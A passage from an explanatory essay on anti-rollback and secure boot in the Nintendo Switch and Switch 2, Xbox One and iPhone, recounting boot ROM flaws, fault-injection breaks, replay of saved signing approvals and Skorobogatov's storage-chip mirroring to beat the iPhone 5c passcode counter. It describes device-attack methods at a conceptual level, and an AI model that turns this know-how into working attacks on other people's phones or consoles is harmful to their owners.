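| 9.1.0 to 9.2.0 | 12 | Burns one fuse, then starts |
| 10.0.0 to 10.0.4 | 13 | Burns two fuses, then starts |

Versions 9.0.0 and 9.0.1 expect the same number of burned fuses, so the fuses do not stop an owner from downgrading from 9.0.1 to 9.0.0. The Xbox 360's fuses would have blocked such a downgrade, but Nintendo's method uses up fuses more slowly. Version 19 expects 20 burned fuses, version 20 expects 21 and version 21 expects 22. According to a copy of the same article on HackerNoon, 32 fuses are available in total, and replacing them inside the chip is possible in theory but far too invasive and expensive to be a real option.

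Attackers did not need to tamper with the fuses. The Switch relies on secure boot, which begins in the boot ROM, to ensure that the fuse check runs.

### Several groups find the same mistake

The mistake was a buffer overflow, in which a program copies data into a fixed space without checking that it fits. Any excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the processor's record of what to run next. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, places the flaw in the boot ROM's recovery mode and notes that an attacker needs physical access to the device's USB connection. According to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), an attacker who exploited the flaw could run any software and read secrets stored in the chip's fuses. The attack needed no soldering, unlike the modchips of earlier decades,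 which were small circuits that people fitted inside a console to defeat its protections.

Kate Temkin, a member of the hobbyist group ReSwitched, reported the flaw to Nvidia. Nintendo and other companies that used the chips also received the warning. Temkin agreed with Nvidia to keep the details private until 15 June 2018, unless another group published first. The group fail0verflow, which had calculated Sony's signing key, had independently found the same flaw. Kotaku Australia reported that fail0verflow told Google, because many devices with Tegra chips run Android, and planned to publish on 25 April. A third group, Team Xecuter, was already advertising a commercial product based on this flaw or a very similar one.

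Neither planned date held. An anonymous person released an attack, and on 23 April Temkin published the full details. Temkin told The Register that once an attack on an unrepairable flaw is circulating, even underground, malicious people can build on it, so the public is better off knowing the details. fail0verflow then published its own attack. It had worried that a modchip maker interested in piracy might release one first.

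The first public break therefore came a little under 14 months after launch. But TechCrunch noted that fail0verflow had first mentioned its discovery of the flaw publicly in early January 2018, so the boot ROM had kept attackers out for ten months at most. Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* describes a dispute over which group was first. At least two groups found the flaw independently within months, so it seems unlikely that it would have stayed hidden much longer.

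The flaw was also older than the Switch. NIST's entry covers Tegra processors released before 2016, so chips with the faulty code had been on sale for more than a year before the Switch launched. Buffer overflows are common and well understood, but perhaps nobody found this one earlier because few people had a strong reason to attack the chip until it was in a popular, locked console. A similar lack of interest may have protected the PlayStation 3 in its early years.

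### Why Nintendo could fix only new consoles

Nvidia had prepared for mistakes in the boot ROM. The factory can burn small corrections, called ipatches, into a chip's fuses, and the chip applies them to the fixed code. But before a device leaves the factory, the manufacturer burns another fuse that permanently blocks access to the fuses that hold these corrections. In a report quoted by Kotaku Australia, Temkin therefore proposed no solution for devices that customers already owned, and suggested telling them about the problem so they could move to other devices.

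Leaving the area open would also have been risky, because an attacker who could write to it might have been able to change the boot code. MITRE uses the Switch to illustrate this trade-off in *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, and warns that owners may have to replace devices with flawed boot code.

Advance notice to Nvidia and Nintendo could therefore protect only consoles not yet made. On 10 July 2018, less than three months after publication, a hobbyist called SciresM said that new consoles in shops were resisting the attack. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) attributed this to a factory correction to the existing chip. Nintendo was also preparing a revised chip, codenamed Mariko, but could protect new consoles without waiting for it. By comparison, Microsoft had taken about three years to protect new Xbox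 360s against fault injection.

Nintendo had sold 17.79 million consoles by 31 March 2018 and 19.67 million by 30 June, according to GamesBeat's *Nintendo Switch has sold 19.7 million consoles, 87 million games to date*. Probably close to 20 million consoles have the flaw and can't be repaired. The figure is approximate because some corrected consoles may have shipped before July, and shops would still have been selling older stock after that. Gematsu (2025) gives total sales of 154.01 million by 30 September 2025, so roughly one Switch in eight has the flaw. The share would have been far larger if Nintendo had taken three years to correct the flaw in new consoles.

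### A check that the attacker can leave out

On an unpatched Switch, the fuses still hold the right number and the official bootloader still checks it correctly. But the attacker takes control in the boot ROM, before the bootloader runs, and can load a different bootloader that skips the check. Unlike someone with the PlayStation 3's signing key, the attacker does not need to put a false version number on old software.

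The flaw gives control only while the console is starting, so the owner has to repeat the attack each time it starts from cold. If the owner starts it normally, the official bootloader counts the fuses and refuses to run software that is too old. Anti-rollback on these consoles therefore works only if the person holding the console doesn't use the attack. It still protects owners against software that arrives over the internet, because a remote attacker cannot use the boot ROM flaw.

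On corrected consoles, the fuses mattered again. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reported that the first ones came with system version 4.1.0, which had a separate software flaw that Nintendo had largely fixed in version 5.0.0. SciresM advised anyone who wanted a hacked console not to update. An owner who updated anyway could not easily go back to the older version. On an uncorrected console, updating hardly mattered, because the boot ROM flaw could be exploited whatever version was installed.

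Attackers later broke into the corrected models with modchips. In 2020, Team Xecuter began selling one that used fault injection, the same kind of attack that had defeated the Xbox 360. *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, says that even modchips are hard to use on the later models because Nvidia added protections against them. Before the factory correction, an attack needed only a cheap accessory; afterward, someone skilled had to open each console and fit a chip.

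### Bans and prosecutions

Nintendo could still ban users from its network even though it could not repair their consoles. SciresM had warned that playing pirated games online could lead to a ban, and TechCrunch expected Nintendo to bar modified consoles and possibly their owners' accounts. A ban works even when the attacker controls all the software on the console, because Nintendo enforces it on its own servers, but it matters much less to an owner who never goes online.

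In February 2022 a US court sentenced a member of Team Xecuter, which sold Switch hacking tools, to 40 months in prison. Prosecution is well suited to businesses that take payments and ship goods, but it could not withdraw the free attack code that Temkin and fail0verflow had published four years earlier.

It is unclear how many people these measures deterred. A permanent flaw in 20 million consoles evidently did not ruin Nintendo's business. The company sold over 130 million more consoles after June 2018, and it sold 37 million Switch games in the three months to September 2025, when the console was over eight years old. But most buyers may never have wanted to modify a console, even without the threat of a ban, so it is impossible to tell from the sales figures how much Nintendo's enforcement mattered. Sales are also a commercial measure of success, and a console maker can tolerate a good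 deal of piracy as long as enough people keep paying.

### Switch 2

Nintendo released the Switch 2 in June 2025, again with an Nvidia chip, but this time a custom one. Nvidia gave a public talk about how it had secured the new chip. *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote* reported that the people who knew the Switch best were calling its successor unhackable, but predicted that someone would eventually break it.

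The first attack on the Switch 2 came a day after launch. David Buchanan found a way to run code inside an ordinary program, but it gave no access to the kernel. Buchanan said it had no practical use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*. In its terms for the console, Nintendo also reserved the right to disable modified consoles, a stronger penalty than a ban. In July 2026 another developer showed an attack that worked offline. Noorali's *Switch 2* (2026) reported that this attack still could not run custom firmware or pirated games.

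A more serious break followed on 22 October 2026, over 16 months after launch, when Sammy Hajhamid announced a software-only attack on the latest firmware, 23.0.1. The attack could run code with the privileges of some of the console's system programs, including the one that manages files, which made it possible to modify games and copy saved games. *jailbreaking the switch 2* (Hajhamid, 2026) describes about two weeks of substantial work with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hajhamid first gave Codex the narrower goal of running code as an ordinary program, but it did not achieve this by itself. Once the attack worked, Codex modified a Switch 2 racing game in a day.

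Ubergizmo's *Nintendo Switch 2 Jailbreak Progress Exposes Early Titles* (2026) notes that the attack did not give control of the kernel or access to the hardware encryption keys. Its effects also disappeared when the console lost power. The attack depended on SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool sold in Nintendo's online shop. Nintendo removed the tool from sale within about a day, so only people who already owned a copy could still use the attack.

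On 10 November, 19 days after Hajhamid's announcement, Nintendo fixed the operating system flaw by releasing version 23.5.0. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, quotes the hobbyist OatmealDome as saying that attackers could still run code inside certain games but could no longer escape to the rest of the system.

None of these attacks reached the boot ROM or got withdrawn software past the version check. As of early December 2026, the Switch 2 has been on sale for 18 months with no publicly known break of its anti-rollback, about four months longer than the original Switch's lasted.

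## Xbox One: twelve years without a public break

The Xbox One held out far longer than the Switch 2 has so far. Microsoft launched it on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its secure boot until March 2026. That break works only on the original model. According to *Tony Chen*, Microsoft's profile of an engineer who worked on the console's security, no other console has held out as long.

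Microsoft's first console withstood attackers for much less time. Andrew Huang extracted the original Xbox's secret boot ROM within three months of launch by tapping the connection between two chips, according to the security company RET2 Systems (2023). Attackers later used fault injection to break the Xbox 360.

### An attack should cost more than ten games

Microsoft first explained the Xbox One's design publicly in 2019. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) described a console that had to resist physical tampering as well as software attacks.

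A console has to be secured against its owner, who can keep the machine at home for years and take it apart, whereas PC security mostly protects the owner from others. Console makers sell their machines below cost, so they see piracy as a threat to the whole business, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the firmware company 3mdeb's notes on the talk.

Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more per console than ten games, or about $600, rather than to be impossible. At $60 a game, a $100 modification pays for itself with the second copied game, while a $700 one takes twelve. The design has failed if anyone can attack a console with a $20 accessory, even if the weakness it uses took years to find.

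Microsoft also assumed that owners would not spend thousands of dollars on the equipment chipmakers use to analyse their products. Yet 3mdeb's notes mention a group that did, buying several Xboxes, stripping the chip layer by layer and working out where to drill to disable its protections. The notes describe the attack as successful, but Chen showed no exact details, so it does not count as a published demonstration. If the notes are accurate and the consoles were Xbox Ones, a well-equipped laboratory was able to defeat the design more than six years before the public break.

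### Trusting only the main chip

Microsoft trusted only the main chip, which it designed with AMD. The chip's 28-nanometre circuits were so small that altering them would be too expensive for a console's owner. Microsoft assumed that attackers could read and change everything else, including the storage, disc drive, memory and the signals on every pin of the chip.

The console therefore keeps games encrypted outside the chip. To load a game, the chip decrypts it and re-encrypts it under a different key before putting it in memory. The operating system is stored in read-only files. The console checks these files at start-up, and each update replaces all of them. Switching the console off and on returns it to a trusted state, even if an attacker had taken control of the operating system.

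A small security processor inside the main chip starts before the rest of the console. It runs the boot ROM, manages secure boot and enforces anti-rollback by using fuses to revoke old software. It also makes each secret key available only at the stage of start-up that needs it. One important key is available only to the boot ROM, so an attacker who takes over the operating system cannot read it.

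The Xbox One's keys change with its software. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), which reproduces a conference abstract by Markus Gaasedelen, explains that breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. On the PlayStation 3, by contrast, an attacker who controlled the kernel could make the console decrypt each new release. If attackers broke almost any layer of the Xbox One's software, Microsoft could recover with an update.

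Microsoft could not replace the boot ROM, so it took more care there. The code is only about 19 kilobytes. According to a summary of Gaasedelen's work by the forum user mike_hearn, Microsoft wrote all of the code in-house and it never leaked. Outsiders had to read it off the chip with an electron microscope, and they found no bugs.

Microsoft had also prepared for fault injection. The boot ROM pauses for random lengths of time, which makes it hard to disturb the chip at the right moment. It checks that no step was skipped, and it runs sensitive parts of its code with restricted privileges to limit the damage from an error there. Microsoft also disabled the signals that engineers normally use to follow a chip's start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* adds that the boot ROM requires two different signatures on the next program.

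Chen's work on the Xbox One led to Pluton, a security processor for Windows computers. Chen told the 2019 audience that Azure Sphere uses the same architecture.

### Partial breaks in 2024

Attackers made some progress before 2026. In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released a software attack on the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series X and S. It gave control of the kernel in one virtual machine, a walled-off part of the system that runs apps. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the developers did not consider it a jailbreak. Owners could already run their own apps in that virtual machine through an official developer mode, and the attack did not allow piracy.

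The attack worked on three versions of the system software. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the next version and removed the app used in the attack from its store, according to *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024), a news page by the hobbyist group Xbox One Research.

The same group also used a weakness in a commercial game to copy other games in decrypted form from ordinary consoles. After an update stopped this, the group found another method that worked on slightly newer versions. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, described friends using copied files to run an Xbox edition of Minecraft on a PC.

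These attacks compromised the console's protection of games, but they did not defeat secure boot or make a console accept withdrawn system software. The Xbox One's anti-rollback therefore survived 2024. If any copied game counts as a break, the console lasted about ten years and seven months.

### The break of March 2026

Gaasedelen, who works at RET2 Systems, presented the full break at RE//verse, a reverse engineering conference in Orlando. Binary Ninja's *RE//verse 2026 Admission (purchased with training)* gives the dates as 5 to 7 March 2026. That is about 12.3 years after the launch, although some headlines rounded it up to 13. Gaasedelen must have succeeded before the talk, so 12.3 years is an upper limit on the time it took to break the console.

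The attack briefly disturbs the chip's power supply and has to cause two separate errors during one start. Semiconductor Engineering puts the chance of each error at roughly 1%, so about one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, compared with about one in four for the fault injection attack on the Xbox 360. At one attempt per second, success would take almost three hours on average. Gaasedelen also needed millions of attempts to find settings that worked at all, and TechSpot reported that this required custom equipment to measure what the chip was doing.

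A successful attempt gives the attacker control of the boot ROM before the console derives its keys or checks any signature. The attacker can then decrypt all the firmware and choose what runs next. As on the original Switch, the attack leaves the fuses unchanged, but the attacker can skip the program that reads them. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called the work an impressive feat and quoted a report that no update can fix the weakness.

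Pure Xbox reported that the attack works only on the 2013 model and needs several hardware modifications, so few owners are likely to try it. mike_hearn thought someone could turn it into a modchip that worked at every start, though perhaps slowly. Microsoft's servers might not detect altered software on such a console, but they could still identify it as a 2013 model and treat it as suspect. TechSpot saw little commercial danger for Microsoft, because newer consoles had largely replaced this one.

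### Strong design or a lack of interest?

The time before a public break includes the wait until a capable person makes a serious attempt and the time that attempt takes. Good design makes the attempt take longer, while a lack of incentive or a shortage of skilled people delays its start. People who followed the Xbox One disagree about which mattered more.

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that the console's best defence was that hardly anyone wanted to hack it. Most of its games also ran on PCs, where pirates could get them more easily. Microsoft's developer mode, which at one time cost $19, let owners run their own programs and emulators (programs that imitate older consoles). The post is careless, mistaking the attack's name, Bliss, for the attacker's. But Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* also notes that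 some of the community thought hacking the console was unnecessary because of developer mode.

Developer mode may have helped protect the Xbox One by dividing its attackers. On the original Xbox, people who wanted to run Linux, their own programs or pirated games all had to defeat the same protection, so they had a reason to help one another. A Hacker News commenter recalled a Microsoft developer saying that the company had meant to separate hobbyists from pirates. fail0verflow made a similar argument about Linux on the PlayStation 3, which Sony later removed. Microsoft kept developer mode but restricted it. Users complained that programs in developer mode got less memory, that Microsoft asked for identity documents, and that consoles banned from its online service could not use the mode.

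The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly. Microsoft opened developer mode to the public only in 2016, when the Xbox One had been on sale for more than two years. The original Switch and the Xbox 360 both had their first public breaks sooner after launch than that. Some games also did not reach the PC, and forum users named *Halo 5* and Microsoft's improved versions of older Xbox games as examples.

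Some evidence also suggests that skilled people were interested from the start. The Hacker News' *4th Member of 'Xbox Underground' Group Pleads Guilty to $100 Million Theft* (2015) reports on four hackers who broke into the networks of Microsoft and other companies and took, among other things, information about the Xbox One before its release. They targeted company data rather than a console's secure boot, so the case shows only that they were interested in the product. On the forum Hacker News, one participant insisted that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 "badly wanted to attack this system" and were "just outgunned". Another suspected that hobbyists who claimed not to care were making excuses. These are anonymous recollections, and people on both sides have reasons to make themselves look good.

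The difficulty of the 2026 attack is better evidence for the design. If the console had been weak and attackers had simply ignored it, the first serious attacker would probably have found something easy. On the Switch, at least two groups independently found the same boot ROM flaw within months. Gaasedelen, by contrast, had to study boot code with no known bugs and then cause two unlikely errors in a row. A forum participant who had followed the project said it took years. The design therefore probably explains several of the 12.3 years, though one person's project is not enough to explain them all.

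Skill and patience seem to have been scarcer than equipment. The blog post mentions a fault injection tool that sells for about $400, below Microsoft's $600 target. Gaasedelen had to build other instruments, but a hobbyist could start without a chipmaker's laboratory. Far fewer people can do this kind of work than can search ordinary software for flaws, and most of them could have chosen a more popular target.

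The PlayStation 4 launched in the same month as the Xbox One, and in 2019 Chen described both consoles as uncracked by pirates and cheats. According to sergioprado.blog, the PlayStation 4 has had several published software attacks but no widely documented break of its hardware root of trust. Attackers could get most of what they wanted without breaking the boot ROM. The Xbox One was unusual because its software also held up for over a decade, which could reflect either better isolation or fewer people looking for flaws.

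### Later models as a test

Microsoft changed the chip in later versions of the console. *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a presentation by a Microsoft security manager, lists protection against fault injection as a feature of the Xbox One X. People who watched Gaasedelen's talk reported on Hacker News that the first chips already contained some of this protection, but Microsoft had not finished debugging it and left it switched off. Later chips had it switched on, and the One X also divided the security functions between two processor cores.

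In March 2026 3DTested's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* reported that nobody had hacked the console's successors either.

| Model | On sale from | Age in March 2026 | Public break of the boot ROM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox One | November 2013 | 12.3 years | March 2026 |
| Xbox One S | August 2016 | 9.6 years | None |
| Xbox One X | November 2017 | 8.3 years | None |
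| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | 5.3 years | None |

The One S and One X run the same games as the original and offer the same developer mode, so their owners have had similar reasons to attack them. If people who know how Gaasedelen succeeded try the later models and fail, the added protection is the likely reason. If one of those models falls quickly, the first break probably took so long more because of a lack of attackers than because of the strength of the original's protection.

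If no one publicly breaks the One X, that would be harder to interpret, because researchers can now use the 2013 model to decrypt the games and much of the software they want to study or preserve, so they have less reason to spend years attacking a One X. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes AI tools that let people with little expertise modify games and get around consoles' restrictions, which should bring a capable attacker sooner. But the article also reports that Microsoft set up a division called Xbox Labs in October 2026 and now embraces such modifications, which gives people less reason to attack its consoles.

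A paid test would better separate the causes of the console's resistance. One skilled team could spend equal time and money attacking the original Xbox One, a One X and a rival console, and publish its failures as well as its successes. Forum participants believed that Microsoft had hired experts to attack its own design. If it did, records of how long they tried and how far they got would show how much of the resistance came from the console's engineering.

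## iPhone: updates approved by a server and counters kept in hardware

Microsoft and Nintendo built consoles that record in their own fuses which software is too old. Apple instead relies on the server approval described earlier, which an iPhone needs each time it installs iOS, its operating system.

An iPhone must also protect its count of wrong passcode entries from rollback. Owners who want to run software Apple has not approved attack the version check, while a thief or a police laboratory with somebody else's phone attacks the counter to get unlimited guesses at the passcode.

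### Replaying saved approvals

Apple signed iOS 2 but did not protect it against downgrades, according to *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* by saurik, who developed Cydia, a catalogue of unofficial iPhone software. Apple added server approval in June 2009, with iOS 3 and the iPhone 3GS.

In the earlier five-version example, a ratchet let an out-of-date device update to the flawed release. A server that approves only the current release prevents this, but it also prevents owners from undoing an update they dislike. saurik's *Caching Apple's Signature Server* gives the example of a business whose email stops working after an update.

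In the first design, the phone's request identified the software and the chip but contained nothing that changed from one request to the next, so Apple's reply for a given phone and version stayed valid forever. An owner could save the reply and present it after Apple had withdrawn the version, and the phone would accept it because Apple's signature and the chip number were both correct. saurik called this replay a "beginner's attack" that any of several simple measures would have stopped.

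Hobbyists began preparing to get around Apple's new protection almost immediately. On 26 June 2009, iClarified's *GeoHot Says iPhone 3GS Owners Should Do This Now* (2009) urged owners to save their approvals through a website set up by George Hotz, who later published the PlayStation 3's signing key. In September Apple released iOS 3.1 and stopped approving 3.0. iClarified's *Saurik Creates Signature Server for iPhone 3GS Jailbreakers* (2009) then reported that saurik had built a server that imitated Apple's and returned the saved approvals, which defeated the protection about three months after its introduction.

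Over 50,000 phones had approvals for iOS 3.0 on file by then. Owners who had missed the deadline could not go back, because a replay can only restore a version that Apple once approved for that phone. Attackers therefore had to collect approvals for every release before anyone knew which would have a useful flaw. saurik automated the job and eventually held the chip numbers of tens of millions of devices. Apple could easily spot and block a few servers making requests for that many phones, so saurik had Cydia collect the approvals from the phones themselves.

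Apple closed the main route with iOS 5, which introduced the random number that makes each approval valid for only one installation. iClarified's *Apple is Aggressively Combating the Ability to Downgrade With SHSH Blobs* (2011) described the change in June, while iOS 5 was still in testing. In slides for a hobbyists' conference, iH8sn0w (2012) wrote that the random number "kills the replay attack". Apple also began to sign one list of all the start-up files instead of signing each file separately. By saurik's estimate, this cut the number of signatures Apple's servers had to make by a factor of 10 to 20.

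Some replays still worked. The first start-up program on older devices could check only the old kind of approval, and Apple could not replace that program on devices already sold. In a few situations the phone also failed to change its random number, so a saved approval matched again. iPad 2 owners could go from iOS 6 back to iOS 5 by first installing iOS 4, which predated the random number. Apple later fixed most of these mistakes, and newer devices could never run the older versions, so by iOS 6 saved approvals had few uses left.

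### Three boot ROM flaws

Server approval protects a phone only if the phone checks for it, and the check starts from the boot ROM. In October 2010 hobbyists released limera1n, which exploited a flaw in the boot ROM of the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4. Apple could not repair the flaw, and owners of these phones could return to any version for which they had a saved approval, despite the random number in iOS 5.

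The next such flaw, checkm8, became public in September 2019. It affected Apple's A5 to A11 chips, according to Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*. Those chips were used in every iPhone from the 4S of 2011 to the X of 2017. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to have the phone in hand and connect it by cable.

On 18 June 2026 the European security company Paradigm Shift published a third in *Introducing usbliter8* (2026). The attack works on the A12 and A13 chips and combines a hardware fault in the USB controller with a mistake in how Apple's firmware configured it. Affected phones include the iPhone XS, XR and 11 and the second-generation iPhone SE of 2020. SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones* reported that an attacker can load unsigned firmware using only a small hobbyist circuit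 board and a cable. Paradigm Shift advised owners to buy newer hardware.

| Flaw made public | Oldest exposed iPhone, and time since its launch | Newest exposed iPhone, and time since its launch |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | iPhone 3GS, 16 months | iPhone 4, 4 months |
| September 2019 | iPhone 4S, 7 years 11 months | iPhone X, 1 year 11 months |
| June 2026 | iPhone XS, 7 years 9 months | iPhone SE (second generation), 6 years 2 months |
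| None by December 2026 | iPhone 12, 6 years 1 month so far | Current models |

The 2019 flaw gives a survival time of two years counting from the iPhone X, or eight counting from the oldest affected phone. Eight years is the better measure of how long the flaw took to find, because Apple carried it through seven generations of chips. The iPhone X's time was short only because it was the newest phone with the flaw.

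Apple told SecurityWeek that the 2026 flaw does not affect the A14, introduced in the iPhone 12, or anything newer, and that it had fixed the flaw in its newer devices years before Paradigm Shift's research. If Apple's engineers fixed it deliberately, they knew of it by 2020, about six years before the public did. But they may have removed it by accident while redesigning that part of the chip.

### What control of the boot ROM did not give

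On an original Switch, an attacker who controls the boot ROM controls nearly everything, but this is not true of most iPhones. Since the iPhone 5s of 2013, Apple has put a second, smaller processor, called the Secure Enclave, inside the main chip. It has its own boot ROM and handles passcodes and encryption keys. *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official*, from Elcomsoft, a company that sells tools for extracting data from phones, says that checkm8 does not affect the Secure Enclave and cannot break the passcode. Without the passcode, checkm8 cannot decrypt most of the files.

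The Secure Enclave has its own anti-rollback. According to Apple, its software needs the same kind of server approval, so an attacker who controls the main processor still can't simply load an old Secure Enclave version with a known flaw.

*The Secure Enclave*, a chapter of Apple's security guide, explains that chips from the A10 onward can also withhold the keys to passcode-protected data when the phone starts in the recovery mode that both checkm8 and the 2026 attack need. The A10 also introduced keys computed partly from a fingerprint of the software that the Secure Enclave is running. If an attacker changes that software, the chip computes different keys and the old data stays unreadable. Unlike a ratchet, this protects the data without preventing the phone from running the wrong software.

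These links between processors let Apple limit the damage from a boot ROM flaw that it could not repair. Just before releasing iOS 16, Apple changed the Secure Enclave's software. After that, Elcomsoft's method could no longer extract the data from an A11 phone if its owner had ever set a passcode, even one since removed.

The separation isn't perfect. 9to5Mac reported that researchers had also found a flaw in the Secure Enclave that Apple cannot patch, and a forum participant said it affects models up to the iPhone X. Paradigm Shift warned that its attack "opens up wider attack vectors" against the Secure Enclave on the A12 and A13, but did not demonstrate such an attack.

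### The iPhone 5c and its passcode counter

The iPhone 5c, launched in September 2013, was among the last iPhones without a Secure Enclave. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) explains how it limited passcode guesses. The phone combined the passcode with a secret key fixed in its main chip, so an attacker had to make every guess on the phone and could not copy the files to a faster computer and guess there. The phone imposed a short wait after five wrong guesses, a one-minute wait after the sixth, and later waits that grew to an hour. The owner could also set it to erase everything after ten wrong guesses.

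However, the phone kept the count in its ordinary storage chip, which exposed it to replay. An attacker who restored an earlier copy of the chip's contents would also restore the old count.

The question became urgent when the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c from one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015. Neither the FBI nor the National Security Agency, which it asked for help, could open the phone. The FBI then obtained a court order requiring Apple to write a special version of iOS without the limits on guessing the passcode. Apple refused. To comply, it would have had to use its signing key to get around its own counter, and any company able to sign new firmware for a product could receive a similar demand.

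Several experts suggested copying the storage chip instead. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters on 24 March 2016 that it "doesn't work". Days later the Justice Department dropped the case, because the FBI had got into the phone by another method.

That September, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge showed that copying did work. He removed the storage chip from an iPhone 5c, worked out the undocumented way the phone communicated with the chip, and restored its contents after each batch of guesses. The parts cost under $100. Computerworld's *The FBI could have saved money with this iPhone 5c hack* reported that the project took four months of spare time.

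Each batch allowed six guesses before the one-minute wait and took 90 seconds including the restoration. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so trying them all takes about 1,667 batches, or roughly 40 hours. Skorobogatov then made working duplicates of the chip so that one could be restored while another was in use, which halved the time per batch to 45 seconds and the total to about 20 hours.

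A six-digit passcode has a hundred times as many possibilities as a four-digit one. Trying them all would take about three months with duplicate chips. Without duplicates, it would require over 160,000 rewrites of a chip that tolerates only a few thousand. A longer passcode therefore protected the owner far more than the counter did, although Apple had designed the counter to stop guessing.

Removing the chip could have destroyed it, and Skorobogatov changed chips by hand, but neither matters much to a police force with one important phone. He thought the approach could work on models up to the iPhone 6 Plus, which used the same type of storage chip, but he did not test them. Apple's security guide suggests that the attack would have been harder on the iPhone 6, because by then the Secure Enclave had its own small memory, separate from the main storage.

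### Counting inside a separate chip

That small memory was an improvement mainly because only the Secure Enclave could reach it. The memory had no security features of its own, so an attacker with access to the connection between the two might still have tampered with it. Starting with the A12 chip in 2018, Apple replaced it with the Secure Storage Component, a separate chip with unchangeable code, its own secret key, a random number generator and sensors that detect physical tampering. It exchanges only encrypted and authenticated messages with the Secure Enclave.

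In the autumn of 2020, starting with products first released then, Apple moved the counting itself into this chip. The second version contains "counter lockboxes", each of which holds a secret needed to decrypt the user's files, a count of attempts and a maximum. An attempt to unlock the phone goes through these steps:

1. The Secure Enclave combines the passcode with its own key and sends the result to the storage chip.
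2. The storage chip adds one to the count.
3. If the count now exceeds the maximum, which is ten on an iPhone, the chip erases the lockbox, and the files become permanently unreadable.
4. Otherwise the chip checks the result. If it is correct, the chip releases the secret and sets the count back to zero.

The chip adds one to the count before it checks a guess, so an attacker can't avoid the count by cutting the power when a guess fails. Copying the phone's main storage doesn't help either, because it holds neither the count nor the secret. The replay-protected memory in many Android phones also blocks unauthorised writes, but Apple's chip does the counting and erasing itself. Even a special version of iOS signed by Apple should not be able to lift the limit on these phones.

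Ten guesses give an attacker one chance in 1,000 against a random four-digit passcode and one in 100,000 against a random six-digit one. The attacker's real odds are better because people choose birthdays and simple patterns.

The same secure storage protects other changes that nobody should be able to reverse, such as removing a fingerprint or a payment card. From the A11 onward, Apple also protects the Secure Enclave's working memory against replay, because that memory is outside the chip and an attacker might tap it. The chip attaches a one-off number to each block of memory, changes the number at every write, and combines all the numbers into a tree of codes whose top never leaves the Secure Enclave. If an attacker puts back an old block, it doesn't match the tree, and the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts.

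### Buyers who prefer silence

Most console attackers wanted to run their own software or sell a product to the public, and publishing their attacks suited them. By contrast, police forces and intelligence agencies pay for access to other people's iPhones, and the intelligence agencies also study Apple's chips themselves.

Prices are rarely public. The Hacker News (2016) reported that the FBI paid almost $1.3 million to unlock the San Bernardino phone, while Tripwire's *Researcher Demonstrates It's Possible to Bypass iOS Passcode Limit* put the payment at $1 million and noted that Skorobogatov had spent less than $100. The comparison is a little unfair, because the FBI bought a method that already worked in March, months before Skorobogatov's existed. Tripwire reported that the purchased method did not rely on copying the storage chip.

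The best-known seller is Cellebrite, an Israeli company. *Anti Forensics Reverse Engineering A Leading Phone Forensic Tool* (Bergin, 2021) quotes its advertising from February 2021, which offered law enforcement a service for extracting encrypted files from iPhones by guessing the passcode. Cellebrite later claimed in its marketing that it could obtain passcodes for "nearly all" current phones, but documents listing the phones it could actually open showed narrower coverage. 9to5Mac reported one list that ran as far as iOS 15, and iphonewalle's *Cellebrite Unable to Unlock iPhones on iOS 17.4 or Later, Leak Reveals* (2024) described another that leaked in 2024.

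| List | Phones | Version of iOS | Could Cellebrite unlock them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | iPhone XR, XS and 11 | Up to 13.7 | Yes |
| Earlier | iPhone XR, XS and 11 | 14 and 15 | No, it needed the passcode |
| 2024 | iPhone XR and 11 | 17.1 to 17.3.1 | Yes, recently added |
| 2024 | iPhone 12 and newer | 17.1 to 17.3.1 | "Coming soon" |
| 2024 | All models | 17.4 and later | No |

Cellebrite lost access to the iPhone XR and 11 and later regained it on newer software, so updates protected their owners only temporarily. A phone in an evidence room gets no updates, and the police can keep it until someone finds a way into the version it is running.

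The gap between the iPhone 11 and 12 in the 2024 list coincides with Apple's change to counting in the storage chip. In *About Cellebrite AFU capabilities on latest iphones*, a forum thread about the leak, participants discussed very fast passcode guessing on the XR, XS and 11. One argued that Cellebrite could probably still exploit much of the security hardware on newer phones but could not get past this added layer. This is plausible, but the iPhone 12 also had a new main chip, which could account for some of the difference. From autumn 2020, Apple sold a few products with both the A12 and the newer storage chip. Comparing them with older A12 devices would separate the two explanations.

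A later list showing access to the iPhone 12 would not prove that someone had defeated its counter, because "unlock" can also mean getting into a phone whose owner has already entered the passcode since switching it on. Such a phone keeps many keys in memory, so an attacker who takes over iOS may be able to read the files without guessing the passcode. In October 2024 Apple responded to this problem by making iPhones restart after three days without being unlocked.
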